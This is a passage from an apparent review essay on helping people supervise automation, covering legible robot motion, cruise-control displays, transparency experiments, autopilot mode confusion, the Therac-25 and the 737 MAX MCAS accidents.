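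Suppose a robot has an obstacle on its direct route and chooses how far to the side to pass, an offset of *y* metres. Let

*J*0 = *y*²  and  *J*1 = *y*² + (*y* − 3)²

The default cost, *J*0, is lowest on the direct route. The true cost, *J*1, adds a penalty of (*y* − 3)² for any offset *y* other than 3 m. For a given *α*, the best offset is 3(1 + *α*)/(1 + 2*α*) m.

| Path | Offset *y* | True cost *J*1 | Evidence for avoidance, relative to the merely avoiding path | Odds that the robot is avoiding the obstacle |
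|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant (minimises *J*0) | 0 m | 9 | 0.001 | 1 to 64 |
| Merely avoiding (minimises *J*1) | 1.5 m | 4.5 | 1 | 13 to 1 |
| Informative, *α* = 1 | 2 m | 5 | 3.5 | 47 to 1 |
| Informative, *α* = 0 | 3 m | 9 | 9.5 | 127 to 1 |

The odds assume an observer who began undecided. They depend on the normalising constants, which are easy to calculate here because the robot chooses only one number. In a realistic problem the constants would be hard to calculate, so the designer would know which motion was most convincing but not whether it was convincing enough. However, McPherson proves that if any motion would convince a particular observer of this kind, the motion that minimises *J*1 − *J*0 will.

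Moving from 1.5 m to 2 m looks worthwhile, because it makes the evidence about 3.5 times stronger and raises the cost by 11 per cent. Going out to 3 m makes the evidence about 9.5 times stronger than at 1.5 m, but doubles the cost.

The example also helps to settle the dispute. A motion is predictable when its *J*1 is low. As the offset grows from 0 to 1.5 m, *J*1 falls and the evidence gets stronger, so predictability and legibility improve together. From 1.5 to 3 m, the evidence keeps getting stronger but *J*1 rises, so the designer has to trade predictability against legibility. Dragan and colleagues deliberately went past the most efficient path. Ordinary navigation methods are not designed to do this, so comparing them is unlikely to reveal a conflict.

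McPherson explains the dispute in much the same way. Legibility and predictability both depend on *J*1, so they tend to agree, but legibility also includes −*J*0, so the best motions for each differ. The thesis describes this extra term as uncorrelated with predictability, which is too strong, because when two cups stand close together, *J*0 and *J*1 rise and fall together and largely cancel out.

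In some problems *α* can't be zero. If the robot is reaching for one of two goals and the effort term is the same under both hypotheses, that term cancels out of *J*1 − *J*0. The difference then keeps falling as the hand ends up farther to the true goal's side, so there is no best motion. Dragan and Srinivasa capped the cost of the path to prevent the same kind of unlimited exaggeration.

McPherson demonstrated the formulation with computed paths. In one case, a simulated vehicle can steer but not change speed. When it merely avoids the undesirable spot, its path looks much like the ignorant one, while the informative path makes the avoidance obvious. Computing the informative path takes about as long as planning an ordinary one, whereas an earlier method for legible motorway driving was too slow to run while the vehicle was moving. This makes the approach practical to try, but it was not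 tested with human subjects, so the thesis does not show that real supervisors would read the paths correctly or intervene less.

### Robots that share a floor with people

A wheeled robot can also show what it is doing by changing speed. Many navigation programs keep the robot away from people by penalising paths through the space around them. When someone walks across the room, that space moves with them and the best path keeps changing. Kruse, Kirsch and colleagues warn in *Evaluating Directional Cost Models in Navigation* that a robot following such paths can appear confused. Their alternative is a "directional" cost, a penalty that makes the robot try to resolve a conflict by changing speed while keeping to its path.

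Suppose a robot and a person are on crossing paths. The robot is 4 m from the crossing point and moving at 1 m/s, and the person is 4.8 m from it and walking at 1.2 m/s, so both would get there in four seconds. If the robot slows to about 0.67 m/s, it arrives after six seconds, when the person is already 2.4 m past. The robot stays on its path, so the person has only its change in speed to interpret.

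Kruse and colleagues complemented their simulations by studying this approach with human participants and a PR2, a two-armed wheeled robot. The idea fits Lichtenthäler and Kirsch's finding that people felt safer when they could predict the robot's direction. It also builds on *Legible robot navigation in the proximity of moving humans* (Kruse, Basili and colleagues, 2012), which compared robots with people and adjusted the costs to suit the situation. The simulated robot moved more like a human as a result, which is encouraging but does not prove that people would understand it better. Slowing down can also be ambiguous, since a robot giving way may look the same as one breaking down for a second or two.

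Groups of robots are harder to read, because the operator has to understand what the group is doing as well as where it is going. Capelli, Santos and Sabattini (2024), in *Toward the Legibility of Multi-robot Systems*, put people in a virtual room with groups of simulated robots that were gathering at a point, moving in formation or spreading out to cover an area. Participants could distinguish these objectives by the motion alone. In earlier experiments by members of the same team, the robots' trajectory, how widely they spread out and how stiffly they held together affected whether people could identify the group's destination.

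This could help with neglect benevolence, because an operator who can see that the robots are still gathering has a reason to wait before giving the next order. But the participants were identifying a normal objective, and recognising a group that has gone wrong may be much harder.

People who work near robots every day ask for simpler changes. Fraune and Knepper's *But Where Are You Going?!* brings together five studies at Amazon warehouses, where robots move carts around the same floor as people. In one, 16 workers walked with a robot and described what they noticed. The study was about the robot's lights, but the workers also commented on its motion, twice as often as on safety. Across the studies, workers wanted robots to drive in straight lines, keep a constant distance from walls and avoid jerks or sudden reversing. They also wanted explicit signals, such as car-style indicators.

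None of them suggested legible motion. In another study, 20 workers and managers acted out the parts of robots and people. When someone playing a robot met a person head-on, they waved or pretended to flash an indicator instead of moving aside early to show which way they would pass.

One of the researchers trained for a shift moving carts, and found that workers rarely used the voice and hand signals they had been taught for intersections with each other. They worked out from context where others were going. Someone with an empty pallet jack was probably heading for the centre of the building, and someone with a full one for the loading docks. Workers may therefore be better at reading motion than their requests suggest. Fraune and Knepper think legible motion could still be useful, and want to test it. They also warn that no one had yet tested the workers' suggestions in the field, and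 that people may dislike a behaviour they asked for once they experience it.

Most groups in the acting study wanted the robot to stop briefly when it detected someone nearby, and some wanted it to turn its body to "look both ways" before entering an intersection. Both movements signal what the robot has detected, which is usually what a supervisor needs to know.

### When expressive motion does harm

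Motion that shows a robot's purpose takes a longer path, and the benefit may not justify the detour. In the tea experiment, participants recognised the cup sooner but did not finish significantly faster overall. A detour may not help at all if the robot's supervisor already understands it.

Expressive motion can also bring the robot closer to obstacles. In one of Dragan and Srinivasa's computed examples, the legible path passes much closer to an obstacle than the predictable path does, because this makes the robot's goal clearer. An operator watching for collisions may then step in. It would be sensible to keep any exaggerated motion within the states that are safe and that the operator also believes are safe.

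Some observers will not reason as the calculation assumes. McPherson notes that people have limited time to think and probably use rules of thumb. They may look only a short way ahead, or be especially cautious when their own safety is at stake. The objective also leaves out what observers believed beforehand, so the same swing might convince an operator who trusts the robot but not one who has just seen it crash. A sideways swing that is obvious from behind the robot may also be almost invisible from the side.

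The most serious danger is that motion can convince an operator that a machine is safe when it isn't. Suppose a designer makes a robot swing 3 m wide at a particular corner, whether or not it has detected anything. The swing is then no evidence that the robot is avoiding the obstacle, because a robot with a broken sensor would do the same. An observer who reasons as in the worked example will still put the odds at 127 to 1 that it is.

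Less extreme versions of this are likely in practice. Suppose a robot swings wide 99 per cent of the time when it is going to cope and 20 per cent of the time when it is not, perhaps because it has detected one obstacle but missed another behind it. Seeing the swing should then raise the operator's odds that the robot will cope by a factor of about five. A wider swing may look more convincing, but it is stronger evidence only if it happens less often when the robot is going to fail.

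The designer should therefore make the robot's expressive turn depend on what it has actually detected, and otherwise keep the robot on its ordinary path. Operators who know where the turn normally begins can then treat a missing turn as a warning. This would help them catch faults and avoid interrupting a robot that is working properly.

People draw conclusions from how a machine moves, even when nobody designed the movement to convey information. When a warehouse robot stopped abruptly for no apparent reason, a worker took this as a sign of good brakes and added, "I think it could stop for a person." The worker did not know what the robot could sense. Fraune and Knepper report that the robots sometimes detected the reflective floor as an object, so the stop may have had nothing to do with detecting people.

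## Choosing what the display tells the operator

A car slows in much the same way whether there is stopped traffic beyond a bend or its radar has mistaken a road sign for a vehicle. Changing the motion won't help the driver distinguish the two, but a display can if it shows the information the controller is acting on. The designer still has to choose what to show, because operators have little time to look and a display can make a fault seem reasonable.

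### Feedback while everything seems normal

Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, argued that automation causes trouble because it works silently, rather than because it does too much. One of his cases comes from a captain's report to NASA. A three-engined airliner had just levelled off at 35,000 feet when the second officer noticed that the fuel level in tank 3 was dropping, although he was feeding all three engines from tank 2. The captain sent him to look at the wing, then saw that the control wheel was turned to the right. When the crew disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft started to roll. Fuel was pouring out of the wing, and the autopilot had been holding the aircraft level as it became unbalanced.

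The autopilot turns the same wheel that the pilots use, so all three crew members could have seen the correction. Norman later took part in an informal replay of the incident in a NASA simulator. The second officer again missed the position of the wheel, although it was in plain view and he had read the report.

In a thought experiment, Norman suggests that a first officer flying by hand would have remarked that the aircraft needed more and more correction. But human crew members can also be silent. Norman describes a commuter aircraft that crashed on Cape Cod in 1979 after its captain became incapacitated during the approach. The captain rarely answered the first officer's calls anyway, so his silence did not alert the first officer. When United Airlines had captains feign incapacitation in a simulator, a quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground.

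The simplest way for a designer to apply this is to show how much correction the automation is applying and how that has changed. Suppose an autopilot can hold the wheel up to 10 degrees off centre, and a leak adds half a degree a minute. An alarm at 9 degrees gives the crew two minutes before the autopilot reaches its limit. A graph of the wheel's position would show a drift of 2.5 degrees after five minutes, with 15 minutes still to go.

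Norman opposed adding alarms because they were already too numerous and unreliable, and warned that constant comments would be like having a back-seat driver. Programming a system to report one known problem is easy, but he thought nobody yet knew how to make automation comment sensibly on problems its designers had not foreseen.

Billings, a NASA researcher, made a similar case for "human-centred automation", which keeps the operator in command and therefore informed. *Pitfalls of Automation* (2011) lists four features he found in many failures: the automation is more complicated than it appears, its functions affect each other in hidden ways, it starts actions by itself, and it does not communicate what it is doing. Because the list comes from failures, it cannot show how often automation with the same features works well.

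Christoffersen and Woods ask for two properties in automation, observability and directability. According to *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), observability means feedback about changes and likely future states, so that operators can anticipate what will happen and recognise an abnormal pattern. Directability means operators can easily redirect the automation once they see a problem. Directability has had much less testing. None of the review's 17 experiments on transparency tested the one model it discusses that includes directability.

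### What it is doing, why, and what it expects next

Chen and colleagues divide transparency into three levels. Level 1 is what the automation is doing and trying to achieve, level 2 is its reasons, and level 3 is what it expects to happen and how certain that is. A cruise control might display "following the red car" for level 1, "slowing because the red car is braking" for level 2, and "expecting to reach 40 mph in five seconds" for level 3. The levels correspond closely to the three questions that pilots ask about automation they do not understand.

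The levels are a useful checklist, but they leave many decisions to the designer. An earlier review cited by van de Merwe and colleagues found that researchers had assigned the same kind of information to different levels, and that similar experiments had produced inconsistent results. The 17 experiments also added information cumulatively, so a display with predictions usually included the reasons as well. It is therefore hard to tell whether a designer with a small screen could show the prediction alone.

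### Two cruise controls and three displays

The Federal Highway Administration's *Driver Acceptance of Connected, Automation-Assisted Cruise Control* (2018) compared the effects of a better display and better control. In a simulator, 96 drivers followed a car travelling at a steady 50 mph along a winding, hilly road for about 20 minutes. Their cruise control was set to keep a two-second gap, or to drive at 55 mph if it detected nothing ahead. The radar often lost the lead car on bends, typically for a couple of seconds, and the driver's car then accelerated towards it while the driver could still see it.

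Half the drivers had an ordinary adaptive cruise control, which could raise its target speed by up to 3.8 mph at once when it lost track of the car ahead. The rest had a "cooperative" version, designed to behave as if it were also receiving radio messages from that car. It raised its target speed by only 1 mph each second and later slowed more gently. The two versions lost track of the car ahead about equally often.

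Each driver also had one of three displays, making six groups of 16. The simplest showed only whether the cruise control was on. The second added a green "TRACKING" or red "NO TRACK" label. The third also had a video of the road, with a green box around the vehicle the radar was tracking.

| Measure | Effect of the control system | Effect of the display |
|---|---|---|
| Time with cruise control on | None (97% ordinary, 98% cooperative) | None |
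| Times the driver braked to cancel it | 2.00 ordinary, 0.68 cooperative | Not significant |
| Workload, which averaged 24 out of 100 | None | None |
| Trust, from 25 questions | Higher for cooperative on all 25, significantly so on 7 | None |
| Time spent looking at the display | Not significant | Almost none for the simplest; more for the other two, but under 2% |

The gentler control system made drivers trust the cruise control more and cancel it less. The only effect of the extra information was to make them look at the display. They looked more on bends and when the gap was small, but never for longer than 0.73 seconds at a time, so the display does not seem to have distracted them much.

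The test was easy for the control system, which left the displays little chance to show a benefit. The researchers had told every driver beforehand that the system could lose the car ahead on hills and curves, and would then accelerate. A driver who knows that and can see the bend does not need a "NO TRACK" message. The video could help even less, because there was only one other vehicle to track. The researchers also told drivers to keep the cruise control on whenever possible, so the time they spent using it is weak evidence of what they would have chosen.

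The video may have had an effect after all. According to the report, drivers in the video group never cancelled the cruise control manually. If that is right, the difference was large, and the researchers' type of statistical test can miss a difference when one group has no events. This remains uncertain because the report does not break down the cancellations by display.

### Showing how close the automation is to its limits

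Ecological interface design, which Vicente and Rasmussen developed for complex systems such as process plants, starts from the physical limits on what a system can do. The display shows those limits and where the system is in relation to them, in a form people can take in at a glance. This should help operators even in situations the designer did not foresee, because the limits still apply.

Seppelt and Lee (2006), in *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, designed a display for a cruise control that could brake at no more than 0.28 g. It showed a yellow shape that moved down the screen as the time gap to the car ahead shrank, grew taller as a collision got closer in time, and widened as the closing speed rose. The shape was a triangle if the driver's car was catching up with the car ahead or matching its speed, and a trapezoid if the car ahead was pulling away. Dashed lines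 marked the braking limit. The colour faded in rain, and the shape froze when the radar failed.

Twenty-four drivers took part in a simulator test, half with the display and half without. In heavy traffic, the car ahead sometimes braked too hard for the cruise control to keep its distance. Drivers without the display had five collisions and those with it had none. The display group also braked more often and kept a longer gap. Drivers stepped in before the worst of the braking on ten occasions in traffic, eight of them in the display group.

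The display made no significant difference to how drivers took over in rain. Most drivers relied little on the cruise control in those conditions, so they experienced few failures. Seppelt and Lee also think the fading colour hid the freezing, which was the sign that the radar had failed. The display doesn't seem to have burdened drivers, because those who had it answered spoken questions faster during the rain drives, in 2.9 seconds on average compared with 4.1 without it.

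The collision result is encouraging, but the evidence for it is weak. An exact test of five collisions against none gives a *p*-value of about 0.06, and that assumes the five collisions were independent. Drivers could also earn up to $5 for keeping a gap of 1.5 seconds, and one of the dashed lines marked roughly that gap, so the display helped them do what they were paid to do. Seppelt and Lee suggest that informing drivers may work better than warning them, but they did not test a warning.

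Drivers do not necessarily learn these limits from experience. *Evaluation of Adaptive Cruise Control Interface Requirements* (Moeckli, Brown and colleagues, 2015) studied 24 people who already used adaptive cruise control in their own cars. Only two knew that it did not detect stopped vehicles. However, only one driver failed to respond to the alerts when the system exceeded its limits in a critical situation, so a well-timed alert can partly compensate for not knowing the limits.

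The two cruise-control displays probably had different effects because "NO TRACK" explained something the drivers already understood, while the moving shape showed closing speed and how much braking remained. Drivers are bad at judging both and can act on them immediately.

### Letting the supervisor feel the command

A controller's command contains information about its goal. Take a simple controller that moves a cursor towards a target at a speed *u* proportional to the distance between them:

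*u* = *K* × (target − cursor)

A supervisor who knows *u* can work backwards to find the target:

target = cursor + *u*/*K*

If *K* is 4.3 per second and the controller is commanding 8.6 cm/s to the right, the target must be 2 cm to the right of the cursor. A supervisor who sees only the cursor has to wait until it reaches the target to learn where the target is.

In *Embodied Supervision*, Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie (2024) simulated a controller of this kind with a realistic human delay. Using the command reduced the error in estimating the target's position by about 30 per cent. They then asked ten people to watch a cursor and three moving targets, and to press a key to show which target the cursor was following. An experimenter stood in for the automation, controlling the cursor with a joystick. In one condition, the participant's own joystick did not move. In the other two, a bar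 connected it to the experimenter's, and the participant either watched it move or rested a hand on it.

| | No access to the command | Saw the joystick move | Felt the joystick move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time with the correct target selected | 86.6% | 84.7% | 88.3% |
| Delay in selecting it | 0.61 s | 0.56 s | 0.49 s |
| Experimenter's tracking error | 1.15 | 1.57 | 1.45 |

Participants were significantly more accurate when they felt the command than when they saw it. The comparison between feeling the command and not having it at all matters more to a designer. Accuracy was only 1.7 percentage points higher when participants felt the command than when they had no command, with no significant difference reported. The true benefit could be larger, because the connecting bar made the experimenter's joystick heavier and the tracking worse, which made the participant's task harder.

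Some participants ignored the moving joystick when they could only see it, and others found it distracting. The airline crew with the fuel leak had the same kind of visual cue and also missed it. A pilot holding the wheel might have felt the correction, though feeling a slow drift over many minutes is a different task from following a cursor.

Gilbert and colleagues planned to replace the experimenter with a motor. A later University of Michigan dissertation includes a study of using passive haptic (touch) feedback to help people take over from automation. There appear to be no published figures on whether the advantage holds with real automation, or on whether feeling the command helps a supervisor recognise a fault.

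### When showing more does not help

On balance, the 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed support transparency. In two similar experiments, people who judged an automated aid's plans with more transparent displays accepted more of the good plans and rejected more of the bad ones, so the displays did more than raise trust. Workload rose in only two of the 17 experiments, in one case apparently because there was more text to read.

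The results were better when people had to approve proposals, or supervise and intervene, than when they only watched. Nine of the experiments measured situation awareness, which is an operator's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. Their results were split between improvement and no effect. Twelve of the experiments used people who were not experts in the task, such as students.

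In the first two of their experiments with licensed nuclear control room operators, Skraaning and Jamieson tested displays that showed, next to each pump, valve or other component, what the automation was doing with it. With these displays, operators reported less workload, responded faster and were better at detecting problems. In the second experiment, operators reported better situation awareness when spoken feedback covered why equipment had failed as well as what had failed.

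The third experiment used automation that ran the whole plant during a start-up. Extra screens listed its past and current actions, its alerts and the steps still to come. The screens did not improve situation awareness or help operators achieve their goals, and operators who had them detected fewer process deviations and checked the plant's information less often. These operators may have watched the automation instead of the plant, or assumed that automation that reported its actions in such detail did not need checking. This experiment changed both the kind of automation and the position of the information, so it can't show which was responsible. Putting the explanation beside the thing it explains is still a sensible precaution.

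The improvement in the second experiment also calls for some caution because operators rated their own awareness. Van de Merwe and colleagues note that the questionnaire may measure confidence more than awareness. In another experiment, a test of people's knowledge showed a benefit from transparency, but this questionnaire did not.

Later maritime research has been more favourable. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 navigators interpret information from a system that avoids collisions and groundings by itself. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency in this setting affected situation awareness and performance but not workload.

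Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested one of the most popular additions to a display, a rating of the automation's confidence in its own advice. In a ship simulation, an aid recommended which way to turn to avoid a collision, and was wrong in a quarter of the cases that needed a turn. Half of the 56 students also saw the confidence rating. Those students followed the advice 75 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the others, and passed no farther from the other ship. When the aid was wrong, they followed it 61 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the others. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the last would be dangerous if it were real.

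The ratings may have failed because they were not very informative. They ranged only from 65 to 80 per cent, while the aid was right about 59 per cent of the time on the hardest problems and every time on the easiest. A student who saw "78 per cent" could not tell that the advice was certain to be correct.

In another experiment, with 72 students, Pharmer and colleagues explained beforehand that the aid took the rules for passing other ships into account. They conclude that students followed good advice more often than in an earlier study, where the aid did not use those rules. Because the aid and the explanation both changed, the experiment cannot show whether the explanation alone made a difference. The size of the gain is also unclear. Students followed advice to turn left 61 per cent of the time, but the paper gives the earlier figure as both 63 per cent and 48 per cent. Students followed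 wrong advice 68 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent before, which is a more promising result.

Pharmer and colleagues also describe a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, in which transparency greatly improved accuracy and moderately improved speed. Transparency also made people depend more on the automation, which helps only when the automation is right.

An explanation can increase dependence even when it describes a weakness. In experiments published in 2003, Dzindolet and colleagues found that people who saw an automated aid make mistakes came to distrust it, even if it was reliable. Telling them why the aid might err restored their trust and made them rely on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted. Seppelt and Lee cite the same work as evidence that such explanations lead to more appropriate reliance. Both accounts can be true, because more trust is appropriate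 only if the aid is good. An operator who is told "It sometimes misses people in dark clothing" may hear an excuse and be reassured. A display is more useful if it shows when the weakness applies, for example by marking the part of the scene that is too dark for the sensor.

### A display for a car that brakes on a clear road

Suppose a car with cooperative cruise control is travelling at 30 m/s (67 mph) towards a bend when it receives a radio message that traffic has stopped 400 m ahead. The controller plans to brake at 2 m/s², which would stop the car in 225 m, and to leave a 25 m gap, so it starts braking 250 m from the queue. The driver cannot see the queue until it is 150 m away. For 3.8 seconds the car brakes for no visible reason, slowing to about 22 m/s.

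If the driver unnecessarily overrides the gentle automatic braking and holds 30 m/s until the queue appears, the driver must brake hard to stop in the same place, at 3.6 m/s² with an instant reaction or 4.7 m/s² after a one-second delay.

The same braking could also be a mistake, like the false decelerations beside lorries in the 1998 cruise control trial. The display therefore has to help the driver tell these cases apart.

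| What the controller is responding to | What the display shows | What the driver can do |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped traffic reported by radio | A queue beyond the bend, with "Stopped traffic 400 m" and "Reported by car ahead" | Let the car brake |
| A lorry that the radar has placed in the driver's lane | A box around the lorry on a picture of the road | Press the accelerator if the lorry is in another lane and the way is clear |
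| A radar signal that matches no known vehicle | A mark at its position, with "Unidentified object" | Look at that spot and get ready to take over |
| Nothing that the system can identify | "Braking fault", with a sound | Take over |

The specification for the display is as follows.

1. **Use the controller's own data.** The display must take the cause from the same signal that triggered the braking, and remove it as soon as the controller stops using it. A separate program that guesses a likely reason could produce a convincing explanation for a fault.

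2. **Show the cause before the braking.** In the example, the message arrives five seconds before the car starts to slow. The display should use that time.

3. **Show where the car will stop.** A line across the picture of the road, 25 m before the queue, lets the driver check the plan against what comes into view.

4. **Give the source and age of the information.** A radio message can be wrong or out of date, and the reason on the display will then be wrong too. "Reported by car ahead, 2 seconds ago" at least tells the driver that the car's own radar has not confirmed it.

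5. **Show how much braking is left.** If the cruise control has the same 0.28 g limit as Seppelt and Lee's, braking at 2 m/s² uses 73 per cent of it. If the stop needs more than the limit, the car should sound an alarm and tell the driver to brake.

6. **Make it readable in half a second.** The longest glance in the Federal Highway Administration's study was 0.73 seconds. The picture and a few words should be close to the driver's view of the road, with no list of past actions or percentage for confidence.

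7. **Leave out what the driver can already see.** When the car slows gently behind a vehicle in plain view, the display needs only its usual outline of that vehicle. If it announces every small change, drivers will learn to ignore it.

8. **Keep the warning after an override.** If the driver presses the accelerator, the car should obey, but the queue should stay on the display with "Automatic braking cancelled". Otherwise the driver may think that the car has changed its mind about the queue.

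## Simplifying modes and training operators to understand them

Some surprises come from the rules the automation follows, and a better display can only partly make up for a confusing rule. A mode may change without a command, the same input may do different things in different modes, or the result may depend on a condition the operator cannot see. Any of these can cause mode confusion, in which the operator believes the automation is in one mode when it is in another.

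*Autopilot Tutor*, by Sherry, Feary and colleagues, describes an airliner autopilot with all of these problems. The pilot turns a wheel on its panel to set how fast the aircraft climbs or descends, and the aircraft normally levels off at the altitude set on the panel. But turning the wheel after the aircraft has begun to level off cancels the manoeuvre, and the aircraft flies through the set altitude. Nothing on the panel warns of this, and the mode display can show the same words whether or not the aircraft will stop at that altitude.

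The autopilot starts to level off by itself, at a height that depends on the rate of climb. If it follows a curve with a vertical acceleration of 0.03 *g*, as in Sherry and colleagues' paper, an aircraft climbing at a rate *v* needs *v*²/(2 × 0.03*g*) of height to level off. That is about 140 feet at 1,000 feet a minute, 575 feet at 2,000 and 1,300 feet at 3,000. In a steep climb, the early start can easily surprise a pilot used to gentle ones.

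### Running two diagrams together

Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed a formal check that can find such traps before anyone flies the aircraft. The designer draws one diagram of the machine and another of what the operator believes about it. In each diagram, boxes stand for modes and arrows for the events that lead from one mode to another. The designer starts both diagrams in matching modes, applies the same events to both, and looks for places where the operator's diagram gives the wrong prediction.

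Here is a simplified autopilot with a wheel like the one above.

| Mode | What the aircraft does | If the pilot turns the wheel | What else changes the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOLD | Stays level | Nothing happens | Setting a higher altitude leads to CLIMB |
| CLIMB | Climbs, and will level off at the set altitude | The rate changes | Getting close to the set altitude leads to CAPTURE |
| CAPTURE | Levels off | The mode changes to FREE CLIMB | Reaching the set altitude leads to HOLD |
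| FREE CLIMB | Climbs, with no altitude to stop at | The rate changes | Setting a higher altitude leads to CLIMB |

The display shows the same label in CLIMB, CAPTURE and FREE CLIMB, so it hides the change to FREE CLIMB. The pilot's diagram has only HOLD and CLIMB. In that diagram, the wheel always changes the rate, and the aircraft always levels off at the set altitude.

| Event | Machine | Pilot's model | Pilot's prediction |
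|---|---|---|---|
| The aircraft is level at 5,000 feet | HOLD | HOLD | Right |
| The pilot sets 10,000 feet and climbs at 2,000 feet a minute | CLIMB | CLIMB | Right |
| The aircraft passes 9,425 feet | CAPTURE | CLIMB | Right, since it will level off |
| At 9,500 feet, the pilot turns the wheel to 1,000 feet a minute | FREE CLIMB | CLIMB | Wrong |
| The aircraft reaches 10,000 feet | FREE CLIMB | HOLD | Wrong, and now visible |

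For the 30 seconds between the last two events, everything the pilot can see fits the wrong mental model. If the pilot had turned the wheel at 9,300 feet, the aircraft would have levelled off as expected.

The trap is already there in the third row, although the pilot's prediction is still right. The designer therefore has to try every input in every combination of modes the two diagrams can reach. The operator's diagram can safely be simpler than the machine's, as long as it keeps the differences that matter. If the wheel did the same thing in CLIMB and CAPTURE, the pilot wouldn't need to know that CAPTURE existed.

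The search also finds working commands that are missing from the operator's model, and commands in the model that do not work. Pilots in Sarter and Woods' study made both kinds of error when they described how to leave the approach mode.

### Two repairs

The better repair here is to remove the hidden transition. If turning the wheel in CAPTURE changes the rate but the aircraft still levels off, the pilot's two-mode model is correct and needs no extra training. The pilot can no longer use the wheel to continue the climb, and would have to set a higher altitude instead. The software must therefore accept a new altitude during CAPTURE. The autopilot in one of Mauro and colleagues' questions did not. After the repair, the designer should repeat the check, because fixing one mismatch can create another.

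Alternatively, the designer can keep the transition and display its condition. A light beside the wheel could show "CANCELS LEVEL-OFF" during CAPTURE, and the mode display could show "NO ALTITUDE LIMIT" in FREE CLIMB. This keeps the function and may be cheaper, but the pilot has to learn what the labels mean and notice them in time. It is the weaker fix because pilots already miss many mode changes on existing displays.

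The example has eight combinations of modes, five of which can occur, so a designer can check it by hand. A system with ten parts that each have four settings has more than a million combinations. For systems like this, engineers use programs called model checkers, which search every combination and, if they find a violation, print the sequence of events that led to it.

*Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, by Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, reviews this kind of work and describes the result as a proof about an "appropriately scaled model" of the system. The proof is only as good as the two diagrams, and the operator's is harder to get right. Drawing it from the manual will reveal faults in the manual, but to find out where real operators will go wrong, it is better to draw it from the wrong answers they gave confidently during elicitation.

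### What the operator is able to know

Training cannot fix some mismatches, and there is a way to prove it. *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (Moses and Shamo, 2013) represents an operator's knowledge in three layers. The first is what the interface shows, and the second is what a trained person recognises from it immediately, such as which of two numbers is larger. The third is a limited set of conclusions from the operator's mental model, each of which the operator can apply only once because there is rarely time for long chains of reasoning.

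This knowledge is "sound" if everything the operator concludes is true, and "adequate" if it also lets the operator recognise every unacceptable state. If an acceptable state and a dangerous one look identical to the operator, any single judgement of "safe" or "dangerous" will be wrong for one of them. The knowledge then cannot be both sound and adequate, so the designer has to change what the operator sees or what the machine does.

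Moses and Shamo apply this to the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six people massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. In two of the accidents, the operator corrected the treatment data so quickly that the machine did not register the change. The screen showed the new values and the machine appeared ready, just as if it had registered the correction, but it treated the patient using the old values. Moses and Shamo propose withholding the "ready" signal until the machine has processed the new data, and they prove that the operator can then know when it is safe to begin.

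The method is limited by its assumption that operators notice the display, understand it and draw their conclusions instantly. The Therac-25 model also leaves out time and the operator's memory of it. An operator told to make corrections slowly might have avoided the overdoses, so although the proof shows that the screen could not reveal the danger, it does not show that every procedure would have failed. The machine is also an easy test because the engineers investigating it had already found its fault. Moses and Shamo acknowledge that most systems will be harder to model, and they warn against adding a display for every fact an operator might need.

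### The 737 MAX

MCAS, the automatic trim program on the 737 MAX, changed mode without a command, gave one pilot input two different effects and depended on several conditions that crews could not see. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how it worked. MCAS became active when the pilot was flying by hand, the flaps were retracted and the angle between the wing and the oncoming air appeared too high. Pilots could stop or reverse its nose-down trim with their thumb switches, but if the measured angle was still too high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

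On Lion Air flight 610, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The first automatic input lasted ten seconds, and later in the flight inputs came about every 18 seconds.

The crew had many cues, but few pointed to MCAS. The captain's control column began shaking at take-off to warn of a stall, and messages appeared that the left and right instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. A message that the two angle sensors disagreed would have been more useful. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian report, Boeing had intended this message for every 737 MAX, but the software showed it only on aircraft with an optional angle indicator. Lion Air was not among the roughly 20 per cent of airlines that had chosen the indicator. Boeing discovered the software discrepancy in 2017 but judged that it did not affect safety.

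The message might not have saved the flight, because its checklist required no action from the crew. Crews also lacked the background to interpret it. The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019) quotes KNKT's finding that the lack of guidance on MCAS in manuals and training made it harder for crews to respond.

The table compares MCAS with what a pilot who knew only the older 737 would probably have expected.

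| What the pilot does | What the pilot expects | What happens with MCAS and a faulty sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Pulls back on the column | The trim motor stops | The motor keeps pushing the nose down |
| Trims the nose up with the thumb switch | The aircraft stays in trim | The nose-down trim returns after five seconds |
| Retracts the flaps | No effect on automatic trim | MCAS can now act |
| Moves the cutout switches on the centre console | The motor stops | The motor stops |

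The first row is the mismatch that Barshi and colleagues identify with their formal model. Like the wheel in the autopilot example, it has one input, two possible results and no visible sign of which to expect. The third row may have mattered just as much. The Lion Air crew extended the flaps again for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from acting, but they had no way of knowing that this had worked, and they retracted them. Barshi and colleagues think the flight could have landed safely if the flaps had stayed out.

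The turning trim wheel in the cockpit was also an ambiguous sign of unwanted MCAS inputs. It turns whenever the stabiliser moves, and an older function called speed trim often moves the stabiliser during ordinary hand-flown climbs. Boeing had nevertheless counted it among the signs by which pilots would recognise those inputs.

The same aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, from Denpasar to Jakarta, and landed safely. After three automatic nose-down movements, the first officer said the column was too heavy to hold. The captain decided that the stabiliser was running away and used the cutout switches to turn off the electric trim motor. When he turned it back on a few minutes later, the problem returned almost immediately, so he turned it off again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. He reported afterwards that the speed trim system was "running to the wrong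 direction". This explanation was wrong, because MCAS had moved the stabiliser, but his procedure worked for either cause.

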